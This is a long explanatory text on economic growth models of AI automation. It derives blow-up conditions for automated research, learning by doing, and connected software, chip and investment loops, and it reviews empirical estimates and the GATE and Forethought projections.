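Leave out the wear term for now. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

dk/da = (c₁/c₂) a^n / k^m.

With the terms in k on one side, both sides are easy to integrate, and the result is that k^(m+1) equals a constant times a^(n+1), plus another constant. Once a is large, the added constant hardly matters, so k is proportional to a^((n+1)/(m+1)). Substituting this into the equation for da/dt leaves a single equation in a single variable:

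da/dt ≈ c a^(1+ε), with ε = (mn−1)/(m+1).

This is the equation from the start of the first section. The time a takes to grow from a₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/(c a^(1+ε)) over that range. The integral is a₀^(−ε)/(cε) if ε is positive and infinite otherwise, so a reaches infinity in finite time exactly when ε is positive. Since m is positive, ε has the same sign as mn − 1, so blow-up requires a loop strength above 1. When a reaches infinity, A and K do too.

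A higher depreciation rate d delays blow-up but doesn't change the threshold. Depreciation removes a fixed percentage of capital each year, but when the loop strength is above 1, the growth rate produced by the feedback rises without limit and eventually far exceeds that percentage. Depreciation can't stop the process from starting either, because ideas don't wear out in this model. As long as there is some capital, A keeps rising until investment outpaces depreciation. If the loop strength is 1 or less, the economy doesn't blow up even without depreciation, and depreciation only slows growth further.

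Trammell and Korinek give a shorter argument as intuition for the same threshold. If capital stays proportional to output, K is proportional to A^(σ/(1−α)), and the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(σf/(1−α) − β). This exponent is positive exactly when the loop strength is above 1. Close to blow-up, though, output grows so fast that capital falls behind it, so the argument overstates the acceleration. With α, f and β at ½ and σ at 1, it gives a growth rate proportional to A^½, while the full equations give A^¼.

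### How the proof came about

Aghion and colleagues published the right condition with a faulty proof. They tried to extend the method of multiplying the two growth rates together. Their last step combines several powers of A into one whose exponent is the loop strength minus 1, but the exponents don't add up to that. In their own example, where α, f and β are ½ and σ is 1, the printed exponents add up to −½ instead of the required 1. The working-paper version of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* contains the same argument.

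Philip Trammell noticed the mistake and posted a correct proof on his website. Charles Jones has since added a margin note to his online copy of the chapter that marks the step as wrong and credits Trammell. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, says he was glad that the correct proof wasn't trivial but always suspected that a cleaner one existed. He made the problem one of his standard tests for AI models. On 13 December 2025, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced the proof described above, except that it differentiated the equation for *a* again instead of dividing one equation by the other. Jones published it on 2 January 2026 and wrote that he wished he had found it himself in 2017.

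This is only a small example of the research automation that the model describes. Jones's prompt contained the equations, the definition of the loop strength and the statement that a singularity occurs when the loop strength exceeds 1. A correct proof was already public, and the AI found a shorter one. To do so, it still had to find the two substitutions that make the problem simple.

The note uses β for the share of research tasks that machines do, which is f here, and γ for the loop strength.

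### What the condition implies for the whole economy

To apply the condition to a real economy, the research equation needs one more adjustment. It assumes that machines working in parallel never duplicate one another's results. If they do so as much as people do, the exponent on capital in research is λf instead of f, and the loop strength becomes

σrf / (1−α).

Economists usually measure technology for a whole economy as output per unit of combined input, so σ is 1. The value of r used here is 0.32, based on the work of Bloom and colleagues on the American economy. Labour's share of income, which gives 1 − α, is about 0.6.

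Suppose machines take over all research in every field and nothing else changes. Then f is 1, and the loop strength is 0.32/0.6 = 0.53. This is well below 1, so automating all research would not by itself make the economy blow up. A blow-up also requires 1 − α to fall below 0.32, so machines would have to take over about 47% of the production tasks that people now do. The table shows the loop strength for other combinations. All these numbers are calculated from the formula.

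| Human production tasks taken over | All research automated | Half | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 47% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 2.7 | 0.53 |

Automation in one sector makes automation in the other more effective. If machines do only half of research, they must take over 73% of human production tasks to reach the threshold. If they do all of production, 1 − α is zero and any positive f is enough. Trammell and Korinek show that this holds for any β. So the fully automated economy in the last section, which accelerated without blowing up, would blow up if machines also did even a small share of research, though this might take a long time.

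Accounting for land and other natural resources changes this conclusion little. Their share of income is below 5%, according to Trammell and Korinek. If machines did all human work but land still earned 5% of income, 1 − α would be 0.05, and machines would need to do only about 16% of research for the loop strength to exceed 1.

The figure of 0.53 depends on r and on labour's share. With a labour share of two thirds, it falls to 0.48, and the required share of production tasks rises to 52%. A higher r would change it more. Trammell and Korinek cite Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that average researcher ability has fallen as a larger share of the population has gone into research. AI developers could avoid this decline by running many copies of their best model. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of r without the decline is about 0.6, and automating research alone then gives a loop strength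 of 1.0, which is the threshold. The claim that automated research can't cause blow-up by itself therefore depends on an estimate of r that could plausibly be wrong by a factor of two.

These calculations also assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, in both production and research. The 47% threshold applies only when abundant machines can make up for scarce labour. If the elasticity in production is below 1, labour limits output however much capital there is, so extra capital no longer adds to the loop by raising output. For that case, Trammell and Korinek use a model in which output is proportional to AL, and the loop strength from automating all research is r, or 0.32. Aghion and colleagues find that partial automation can't produce a blow-up when the elasticity is below 1, because the remaining human tasks limit growth.

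Aghion and colleagues show that steady automation can still sustain growth when the elasticity is below 1, in research as well as in production. At the rates in the last section's example, the effective research effort of a fixed number of people grows by about 2% a year, so at r = 0.32 technology grows by about 0.6% a year.

The blow-up condition also assumes that λ stays the same however much effort goes into research. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which the growth rate of technology has a ceiling that no number of researchers can raise, perhaps because some experiments must be done in sequence. In these models, automating research only brings that growth rate closer to the ceiling, unless better technology also raises the ceiling.

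The second is that someone keeps paying for research. A company that develops a better process profits from it only until a rival develops a better one. If innovations arrive faster and faster, that period shrinks towards zero, and the incentive to invest in research shrinks with it. Aghion and colleagues model a case in which each innovation has two stages and AI speeds up only the first. The return to the human work in the second stage falls so far that growth slows. This problem is smaller for a government, or for a company that uses its own improvements in its next round of research, because neither relies only on selling each improvement before a rival overtakes it.

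## Learning by doing as a route to blow-up without research

In models of automated research, someone has to pay for the research. But factories also improve as a by-product of production, because workers and engineers find and correct faults in the process. Economists call this learning by doing. More output brings more experience, which raises productivity. Higher productivity allows more investment in machines, which raise output further. In principle, this loop could blow up without any research by humans or machines.

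### Wright's curve and Arrow's model

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an airframe fell as a factory built more of the same type. As *Learning by Doing* (2011) states the relation, labour for the nth airframe is proportional to n^(−1/3). Each doubling of n therefore cuts labour by 21%, whether the factory goes from 10 airframes to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The general version, known as Wright's law, is

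unit cost = constant × Q^(−b)

where Q is cumulative output and b is the learning exponent. The percentage fall in cost per doubling is the learning rate, and a learning rate of 20% means that b is about 0.32. Wright himself was careful not to call his result a learning curve, as Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out, and he offered three different explanations for it.

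Arrow (1962), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, built the idea into a growth model. Economists at the time assumed that technology improved at a fixed rate each year. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, likens this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Arrow wanted an explanation that didn't rely on the passage of time. He argued that people learn by solving problems and soon stop learning from repeating the same task. He therefore measured experience by cumulative investment, since every new machine changes working conditions and brings new problems.

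In Arrow's model, newer machines need less labour than older ones but produce no more. The long-run growth rate of output is then the growth rate of the workforce divided by one minus the learning exponent. With Wright's exponent of one third, output grows 1.5% a year if the workforce grows 1% a year. Output does not blow up, but the model leaves out automation.

### The condition for blow-up

Suppose instead that experience raises the productivity of labour and machines alike. With fixed labour, and units that make the constants disappear, output is

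dQ/dt = Q^b K^α.

If the economy saves a constant share s of output and machines never wear out, each unit of output adds one unit to Q and s units to K. Whatever the starting amounts, K therefore becomes proportional to Q as both grow. Substituting sQ for K gives

dQ/dt = s^α Q^(b+α).

This is the hyperbolic equation with ε = b + α − 1, so the economy blows up only if b + α exceeds 1. With a 20% learning rate, the capital share has to be above 0.68, which is about twice the usual benchmark of one third.

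The table shows what happens if cumulative output initially grows at 10% a year. These figures, like the others in this subsection, are calculated from the formulas, not taken from published estimates.

| Capital share, α | b + α | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.66 | growth rate halves in 29 years |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | growth rate halves in 56 years |
| 0.68 | 1.00 | growth stays at 10% |
| 0.80 | 1.12 | blow-up after 82 years |
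| 0.90 | 1.22 | blow-up after 45 years |
| 1.00 | 1.32 | blow-up after 31 years |

The last row shows full automation of production. In that case, annual output grows faster than cumulative output, starting at about 13% a year. If annual output, rather than cumulative output, starts out growing at 10% a year, blow-up takes 41 years.

As in the model of automated research, depreciation delays blow-up at a given saving rate but doesn't change the threshold. At a given starting growth rate, however, depreciation makes blow-up come sooner, because part of the initial investment only replaces worn-out machines, and the share needed for this soon becomes negligible. If 5% of machines wear out each year, and capital and cumulative output both initially grow at 10%, the date in the last row comes between four and five years sooner.

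Under full automation, production can shrink towards zero if machines wear out faster than they can replace themselves and the economy doesn't learn enough in time. This risk is absent as long as people do some of the work, because a shrinking capital stock then leaves more labour for each remaining machine, so production never dies out and experience keeps accumulating. Forgetting creates a similar problem at any capital share. If some experience fades each year, an economy above the threshold still has to start out large enough to gain experience faster than it loses it.

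Trammell and Korinek study a more general model, inspired by Robin Hanson's 2001 work, in which production generates ideas. Their condition for blow-up reduces to b + α > 1 when technology follows Wright's law. Below this threshold, a growing workforce leads to a balanced growth path on which output grows (1−α)/(1−α−b) times as fast as the workforce. When b is 0.32, this multiple is 1.9 at a capital share of one third and 5.1 at a share of 0.6. Partial automation of production can therefore raise growth considerably even when it can't cause a blow-up.

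Learning by doing also fits the idea production function, with production as the research effort. In that notation, λ = 1, β = 1/b and r = b. Here r is 0.32, which happens to match its value in the last section's calculation for the American economy, where a blow-up required machines to do all research and the capital share to exceed 0.68. Learning by doing gives the same capital share threshold without automated research. Adding the two loops together would be a mistake, because the same improvements may appear in both estimates.

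How much the condition matters in practice depends on which inputs experience saves. Wright's airframe relation concerns labour. If learning saves labour but not machines, as in Arrow's model, the exponent on Q becomes α + (1−α)/3 instead of α + b. This is below 1 whenever α is below 1, so the economy can't blow up, however much of production is automated. Automation removes the labour that learning was saving, and full automation leaves only ordinary exponential growth. Groth (2015), in *Perspectives on Learning by Doing and Learning by Investing*, describes a similar case in which, as long as the workforce grows, learning sustains growth in income per person without an explosion.

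### What memory-chip makers learned

Chip factories are a better case for blow-up, because learning there saves machines as well as labour. Early in a chip's production, as much as 90% of output can be defective, but this can fall below 10% with experience. The same equipment then produces about nine times as many working chips.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured this learning for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. They used quarterly shipment data from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of chip from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. Without cost data, they inferred each firm's costs from the market price, the firm's market share and an assumed response of demand to price. The learning rate averaged about 20%.

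The table gives their estimates with and without a time trend, which allows costs to change each quarter for reasons other than experience. The capital share needed for blow-up would be 1 − b if a whole economy learned the way makers of that chip did.

| Chip | Learning rate | Capital share needed | Learning rate with time trend | Capital share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 21.5% | 0.65 | 22.0% | 0.64 |
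| 16K | 28.7% | 0.51 | 20.1% | 0.68 |
| 16K, 5-volt | 14.0% | 0.78 | 18.5% | 0.71 |
| 64K | 22.9% | 0.63 | 22.1% | 0.64 |
| 256K | 19.6% | 0.69 | 21.3% | 0.65 |
| 1M | 18.4% | 0.71 | 1.3% | 0.98 |
| 4M | 18.7% | 0.70 | 31.5% | 0.46 |
| 16M | 16.0% | 0.75 | 6.7% | 0.90 |

Adding a time trend barely changes the average learning rate, but it greatly changes the estimates for the last three generations of chips. For the 1M chip, the estimated learning rate falls almost to zero. For the 4M chip, it jumps to 31.5%, and the trend implies that costs would have risen by about 17% a quarter without new experience, which is hard to believe. The data for these three generations are not enough to separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time.

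Irwin and Klenow also found that a firm learned more than three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by another firm. However, the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so a firm usually learned more in total from other firms' output than from its own. Firms learned as much from a chip made abroad as from one made by another firm in their own country. These findings support using one Q for a whole industry, at least within a single generation of chip.

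### Separating experience from time

Whether output blows up in the growth models depends on whether costs fall with experience or with time. If costs fall only with time, full automation of production leads to at most double-exponential growth, as in the earlier models without automated research.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the two explanations on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data each. It repeatedly fitted each rule to the early part of a series and scored its forecasts of the later part. Wright's law did best, but a generalised Moore's law, under which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, was close behind. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between rules.

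An argument Devendra Sahal made in 1979 explains the near-tie. Suppose that cumulative output doubles every three years, roughly the pace of solar panels when Nagy and colleagues wrote, and that costs fall 7.2% a year. Costs then also fall 20% per doubling. Cost will fit perfectly against either time or cumulative output, so the fit can't show which one is the cause. In general, the measured b is the rate at which costs fall divided by the rate at which cumulative output grows. Nagy and colleagues found that this identity held closely across their technologies, because output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

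The two rules would make different predictions if the pace of growth changed. If output started doubling every year instead of every three, Wright's law would predict that costs fall 20% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 7.2%. Automated production would create this situation, but the database had too few cases in which output wasn't growing exponentially to show which rule would hold.

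Random fluctuations in output help less than one might expect in telling Wright's law apart from a time trend, because cumulative output smooths them out. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) worked this out formally and tested it on 51 products. If Wright's law is true, it should forecast clearly better than a time trend only when the growth of experience varies a lot, and in their data that growth usually didn't vary much.

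Reverse causality is also a problem. When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, so falling costs raise cumulative output. William Nordhaus derived a formula for the resulting bias. For example, suppose costs fall 5% a year for reasons unrelated to experience, each 1% cut in price raises sales by 1.8%, and demand grows by another 6% a year on its own. Output then grows 15% a year, and the measured b is 5/15, or one third. This looks like a classic 20% learning curve, even though none of the fall in costs came from production experience. Thompson found the same kind of false learning effect in simulations.

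The Second World War provides a better test, because military needs set demand and production rose and fell abruptly. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) assembled 152 monthly series of labour hours per ship, aircraft or vehicle, early and late unit costs for 523 products, and ten indices of contract prices. They attribute the fall in costs about equally to experience and a time trend. If the same split applied to the 20% curve, b would be about 0.16. The capital share needed for blow-up would rise to 0.84, and the 31-year wait under full automation would double, leaving aside any growth from the time trend.

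### Experience, scale or research

Even a real effect of cumulative output is not necessarily learning by doing. As cumulative output rises, factories also get larger, which lowers unit costs, and firms can afford more engineers and better equipment.

Scale alone doesn't explain the wartime data. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours needed per car continued to fall. But Kazuhiro Mishina found that productivity at the Boeing plant that made the B-17 bomber stopped growing when production slowed. Lafond and colleagues say that his result doesn't generalise to the other products in their data. In the forecasting tests, a rule based only on annual output was only slightly worse than Wright's law at short horizons, so Nagy and colleagues concluded that economies of scale matter too.

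Research is harder to rule out. A study of a chemical company by Gavin Sinclair and colleagues found that cost followed experience most closely for products on which the company had run specific research projects. They argued that high past output makes a firm expect high future output, which makes research worth paying for. Hatch and Mowery conclude in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that the learning curve for chips comes from deliberate work to raise yields, not from production volume itself. Irwin and Klenow had no data on research spending after production of a chip began, so their 20% may include the results of such work. The wartime study can't separate the effects of research from those of production experience either.

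This affects how far a learning curve can be extended. If learning comes automatically from production, a tenfold increase in output brings the usual cost reductions. If it comes from engineers' work, the curve holds only as long as engineering effort keeps up with output. In a fully automated factory with human engineers, output could grow faster than engineering effort, and learning would slow. Machines would have to do the engineering to keep the curve going, and the loop would then depend on research.

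### Why curves flatten and start again

For the economy to blow up, b has to stay above 1 − α however large Q becomes, but many sources of learning run out. A chip factory that raises its yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of a working chip by a factor of nine, which takes about ten doublings at a 20% learning rate. Raising the yield to 100% would then cut the cost by only another 10%.

Curves also flatten when experience improves only some parts of a product. If half the initial cost falls by 20% per doubling and the other half never falls, the first doubling cuts the total by 10%, but the eleventh cuts it by only 2%. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) tries to account for this in equipment that makes hydrogen from water. It separates learning by component and by competing design, since experience with one need not improve another. If two designs split the market equally and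 share no knowledge, each is a full doubling behind where a single design would be, and costs 25% more at a 20% learning rate. Nuclear reactors have in some cases become more expensive with experience. For renewable energy, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares models in which a country learns from installations worldwide with models in which it learns only from its own.

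A new product generation can start a new learning curve, but much of the old experience then loses its value. Irwin and Klenow found economically important learning from one generation of memory chip to the next in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. Seven firms without experience of 16K chips successfully entered the market for 64K chips, while five established firms left. In *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing*, Jovanovic and Nyarko explain that expertise is partly specific to a technology, so producers lose more of it when they make a larger jump to a new one. A highly skilled producer may therefore prefer never to switch, and stop growing as a result.

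Groth suggests that a steady supply of new products, each with a lot still to be learned about making it, could keep learning going across the whole economy. In a blow-up, new products would have to arrive faster and faster. If each generation's learning curve lasts for ten doublings of cumulative output, as in the yield example, then on the 31-year path the first generation's curve lasts 28 years, the second's three years and the third's about four months. Memory-chip generations in Irwin and Klenow's data lasted three to five years, and each new one had to be designed before anyone could gain experience in making it.

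## Software, chips, general research and investment as connected loops

The models so far have followed one or two loops at a time, but AI development has several that overlap. Better chips let a developer run more AI systems. Those systems can help write better AI software, which lets the same chips do more work, including designing the next chips. AI systems that do paid work elsewhere in the economy also raise output, which pays for more chips and research.

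*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) combines these loops in one model and derives a single condition for blow-up. The paper uses "explosive" to mean super-exponential growth, not growth above 30% a year. Korinek did this research at the University of Virginia and now works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic.

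### Two fields that improve each other

Take AI software and chip technology. Let S be algorithmic efficiency and H the computing power that a dollar's worth of chips provides. Suppose that research in each field gets harder as the field advances but gets a boost from progress in the other:

dS/dt = S^(1−β_S) H^p

dH/dt = H^(1−β_H) S^q

The exponents p and q measure the spillovers between the two fields. Both βs are positive, so if either field stopped advancing, growth in the other would fade.

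To see what happens when neither stands still, follow an improvement around the loop. Chips that are 1% better eventually raise software efficiency by p/β_S%, and software that is 1% better eventually raises chip technology by q/β_H%. A full loop therefore multiplies an improvement by pq/(β_S β_H), and both technologies blow up in finite time if

pq > β_S β_H.

This means the product of the spillovers must exceed the product of the βs. The proof for capital and technology also applies here, because replacing S with S^(β_S) and H with H^(β_H) produces the same pair of equations.

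For example, suppose β_S is 1, β_H is 0.5, p is 0.9 and q is 0.6. A 1% improvement in chips then improves software by 0.9%, and a 1% improvement in software improves chips by 1.2%. The product of these effects is 1.08, so each trip around the loop produces an improvement 8% larger than the last. Neither field could sustain steady growth by itself, but together they blow up. If p were 0.7, the product would be 0.84 and growth would fade. If either spillover were zero, there would be no loop, however large the other was.

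With more than two sectors, an improvement can travel by many routes at once. The general condition uses a matrix, a table with one row and one column for each sector. Each entry gives the percentage by which a 1% improvement in the column's sector eventually raises the row's sector. Start with any mix of improvements and apply the table again and again. The mix usually settles into fixed proportions, and from then on each step multiplies every sector's improvement by the same number. Mathematicians call this number the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. It plays the part of loop strength for the whole network, and growth is explosive if it is above 1. (In the two-field example it is about 1.04, the square root of 1.08, because going around the loop takes two steps.)

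A field that seems unable to blow up by itself may still belong to a network that does, so it isn't enough to check each field separately for diminishing returns.

### One condition for four sectors

To apply this to the economy, Davidson and colleagues consider software research, chip research, general research and the production of goods and services. AI systems can work in all four. Let X be AI labour, the total amount of work that AI systems can do:

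X = S H K

K is capital, and a constant share of it goes into chips. Multiplying by H turns money spent on chips into computing power, and multiplying by S turns computing power into work.

In each sector, AI does a share f of the tasks that people do today. For example, an f_Y of 0.13 means that AI has taken over 13% of human production tasks, in addition to the tasks older machines already do. The capital share α therefore stays at its present value. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1.

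Now suppose that AI labour rises by 1%.

| Sector | First effect | What eventually comes back as AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | f_S% more research effort | f_S r_S% |
| Chip research | f_H% more research effort | f_H r_H% |
| Production | f_Y% more labour | f_Y% |
| General research | f_A% more research effort | f_A r_A/(1−α)% |

The first two rows follow from the definition of r, since better software and better chips each raise X in proportion. In production, f_Y% more labour raises output by (1−α)f_Y%. Reinvestment multiplies this gain by 1/(1−α), as it did in the models of automated production, so output and capital both rise by f_Y%, and the economy owns f_Y% more chips. General research improves technology by f_A r_A%, and reinvestment also multiplies that gain by 1/(1−α).

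Growth is explosive if the amounts that come back add up to more than the original 1%:

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α) > 1

The network of loops reduces to a sum because every loop passes through the same stock of AI labour. Davidson and colleagues distinguish a technological loop, in which research sectors make one another more productive, from an economic loop, in which higher output finances further research. In the formula, software and chips raise AI labour directly, while general research and investment raise it through output.

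If AI does no software or chip research, the formula reduces to the earlier condition for the whole economy. That condition reached its threshold when machines did all general research and 47% of human production tasks. Substituting those values into the formula gives 0.47 + 0.53 = 1.

### How much automation is enough

Davidson and colleagues set r_S at about 1, r_H at 5, r_A at 0.32 and labour's share of income at 0.6. They take the returns to research from historical comparisons of research effort with progress. With these values, fully automating production adds 1 to the loop strength, automating software research adds 1, automating chip research adds 5 and automating general research adds 0.53. The table shows what share of tasks AI must take over to reach the threshold. The paper reports the thresholds for all sectors, for software and chips together, and for each of the two alone.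 The remaining rows apply the same formula.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Loop strength if fully automated | Share needed for blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 7.5 | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
| Everything except chip research | 2.5 | 39% |
| Software research only | about 1 | about 100% |
| General research only | 0.53 | none is enough |

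Chip research has the largest effect on these results. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper by the same four authors, says that automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in final production. The values above give a ratio of five. With either ratio, a single number, the one for chip research, accounts for most of the distance to the 13% threshold.

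It is a very strong assumption that r_H will stay at 5, because it means that permanently doubling research effort would eventually make chips 2^5, or 32, times as good. Lowering r_H to 2 would raise the threshold for uniform automation from 13% to 22%, and lowering it to 1 would raise the threshold to 28%. Halving r_S to 0.5 would raise it only to 14%. But r_S determines whether software research alone can cause a blow-up, and its value of about 1 is almost exactly on the boundary.

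The thresholds are low partly because, like the earlier 47% threshold, they are calculated by assuming an elasticity of 1. When AI does 13% of the tasks in a research field, ten times as much AI labour raises research effort by 35%, and a million times as much raises it sixfold. Under this assumption, the other 87% of tasks never stop further progress. Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks from unautomated tasks important in the real economy, but argue that automating new tasks fast enough can overcome them.

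Below the threshold, automation already raises long-run growth, at first slowly and then steeply, because gains accumulate over successive rounds. The column estimates that the growth rate doubles when AI takes over 8% of tasks, which is well over half of the way to a blow-up. With 4% of tasks automated everywhere, the loop strength is 0.3, and an initial improvement in AI labour grows to 1.4 times its size after all rounds. With 8%, it grows to 2.5 times its size, and with 12%, to about ten times. Feedback from AI could therefore make an economy grow much faster while it remains on a balanced growth path.

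The shares weight tasks by their importance in production, and a task counts as automated only if AI takes over all of it, so that more computing power gets more of it done. A tool that makes a programmer 13% faster at everything hasn't automated 13% of programming in this sense. If the programmer is still needed for each task, adding computing power soon stops helping.

### A singularity in six years

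The condition shows whether the model blows up but not when. To estimate the timing, Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. The loop strengths in the table follow from the formula.

| Automation | Loop strength | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 years |
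| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 years |

The clock starts with that much automation already in place, so none of these is a calendar date.

In the fastest case, automating 5% of tasks outside software research matters more than it seems. Full automation of software research gives a loop strength of about 1, which is the threshold for blow-up, and the other sectors add 0.33, three quarters of it from chip research. With this addition, r_S can fall to 0.67 before the total drops below 1. If r_S were 0.5, AI would need to take over about 8% of tasks elsewhere to reach the threshold.

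Automating 20% of every sector gives a higher loop strength than the six-year case but takes 50% longer, probably because of how fast each sector is moving at the start. A technology speeds up only if research effort grows faster than the technology's current growth rate divided by r. According to the column, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, so software efficiency has roughly tripled each year. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown 3.3-fold a year. If efficiency gains in training carry over to running the systems, AI labour is growing about tenfold a year.

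With r_S at 1, software keeps tripling each year only if research effort also triples each year. When AI does all software research, research effort grows tenfold a year, so software progress accelerates at once. When AI does 20% of it, tenfold growth in AI labour raises research effort by a factor of only 10^0.2, or 1.6. Unless the human research staff also grows quickly, software progress slows at first. The acceleration then has to come mainly from chips, which respond strongly to research but start from a much lower growth rate, about 40% a year at the pace of Moore's law.

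Fast starting growth is thus important to the six-year result, but it is uncertain because the recent growth in computing power has relied on rapidly rising investment. Developers' spending on chips can grow faster than the economy only while AI's share of total spending is rising, and that share has a limit.

The simulated economy invests about two thirds of its output. Davidson and colleagues call this unrealistic, and an appendix to the paper sets out a slower case. A higher investment share makes capital grow much faster. If capital is worth three years of output and 5% of it wears out each year, it grows by roughly 3% a year when the economy invests a quarter of output, which is close to the usual share, and by roughly 17% when it invests two thirds.

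Like depreciation, a lower investment rate delays blow-up without changing the threshold. The delay can be very long when the loop strength is only a little above 1; according to the column, output may then take many decades to diverge. A threshold of 13% and a singularity within six years are therefore separate claims. The threshold depends on the returns to research and the elasticity of substitution, while a singularity within six years also requires high investment and fast progress at the start.

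Even on a six-year path, much of the change would come late. In the simplest hyperbolic model, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left, so it doubles over the first three years, again over the next year and a half, and again over the nine months after that.

### A model in which society chooses how much to invest

Davidson and colleagues set the investment rate and the automated shares in advance. *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is designed to explain both. It comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which offers it as an online simulator. GATE is an integrated assessment model. Such models are best known from climate economics, where they combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate. GATE instead combines a model of the economy with a model of how developers build AI.

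In each period, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to maximise the value of present and future consumption. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Using it to train AI systems increases the share of tasks they can do, and using it to run them increases the amount of work they do.

Developers can partly substitute computing power used to run a system for computing power used to train it, because a system can solve harder problems when it has more computing power to work with. In *GATE*, replacing a tenfold increase in training takes 10 to 100 times as much computing power in running. For instance, a system trained with 10^30 operations might match one trained with 10^31 if it uses 100 times as much computing power on the task. This substitution works only over a few factors of ten, so developers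 eventually need larger training runs.

In GATE, research on software and chips follows the idea production function, but the input is money instead of labour. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, better software directly provides more AI researchers. In GATE, it has to raise output first, and the planner can then spend some of the extra output on research. However, higher output then benefits all research, whether or not AI does any of it. If GATE had an elasticity of 1 and no physical limits, its loop strength would be f_Y(1 + r_S + r_H). With the returns used above, AI would then need to take over only about 14% of production tasks to reach the threshold. That figure is probably too low, because when people do the research, some of the extra money goes into higher wages instead of more research effort.

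GATE itself can't blow up, because it includes physical limits on software efficiency, chip efficiency and total usable computing power. It also makes chip production more expensive when investment rises quickly. Software improvements in the model apply to every chip in use, but hardware improvements apply only to new ones. The elasticity between tasks is about 0.6 in the default settings, so human tasks limit output more than they do in the simulation above. GATE also leaves out growth in general technology, which removes the last term of the condition.

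Despite these restraints, growth in the model rises quickly. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the economy can grow by more than 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to do about 50% to 70% of tasks. They then assumed, all at once, that developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors don't know how much work AI will ever be able to automate, and that workers who lose a task to AI can't move to another. With these obstacles, growth was still 12% a year when 40% of tasks were automated, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia in the twentieth century, and it exceeded 30% around full automation.

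These results make it harder to argue that a realistic elasticity alone would keep growth normal. But some of the model's predictions are clearly wrong. It put optimal AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Including the obstacles to research and investor uncertainty lowered this only to about 15%. Stargate, OpenAI's plan for AI data centres and one of the largest commitments at the time, came to $500 billion. The model also forecast 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely.

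The planner invests so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and automating their work sooner justifies enormous spending in advance. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that actual investment is too low, although they acknowledge that investors may see something the model misses. That explanation deserves at least as much weight, because investors have strong reasons to look for returns of this size. GATE and the simulation by Davidson and colleagues both reach their fastest growth at levels of investment that no one has observed, so their agreement is not much evidence about dates.

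The two models give different results for software. Potlogea and Ho say that the software explosion people usually describe, in which AI improves rapidly while the economy changes little, is impossible in GATE. Software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at roughly 1,000% a year. This result follows from GATE's use of money as the research input. It isn't evidence against such an explosion, because a developer whose AI systems improve their own code can get more research from the same chips without any growth in world output.

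### Forethought's odds for each loop

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough probabilities that AI progress would accelerate once AI does all the work in a loop. It describes itself as a rough research note and draws on then-unpublished mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, so it isn't independent of the paper discussed above.

Forethought treats chip technology and chip production as separate loops. The chip technology loop covers research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds chipmaking equipment. In the chip production loop, robots and AI systems build factories and chips.

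| Loops that AI fully automates | Probability that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 65% |
| Chip production | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

For software, Forethought puts r at around 1, with a reasonable range from 0.5 to 2, so the even odds are unsurprising.

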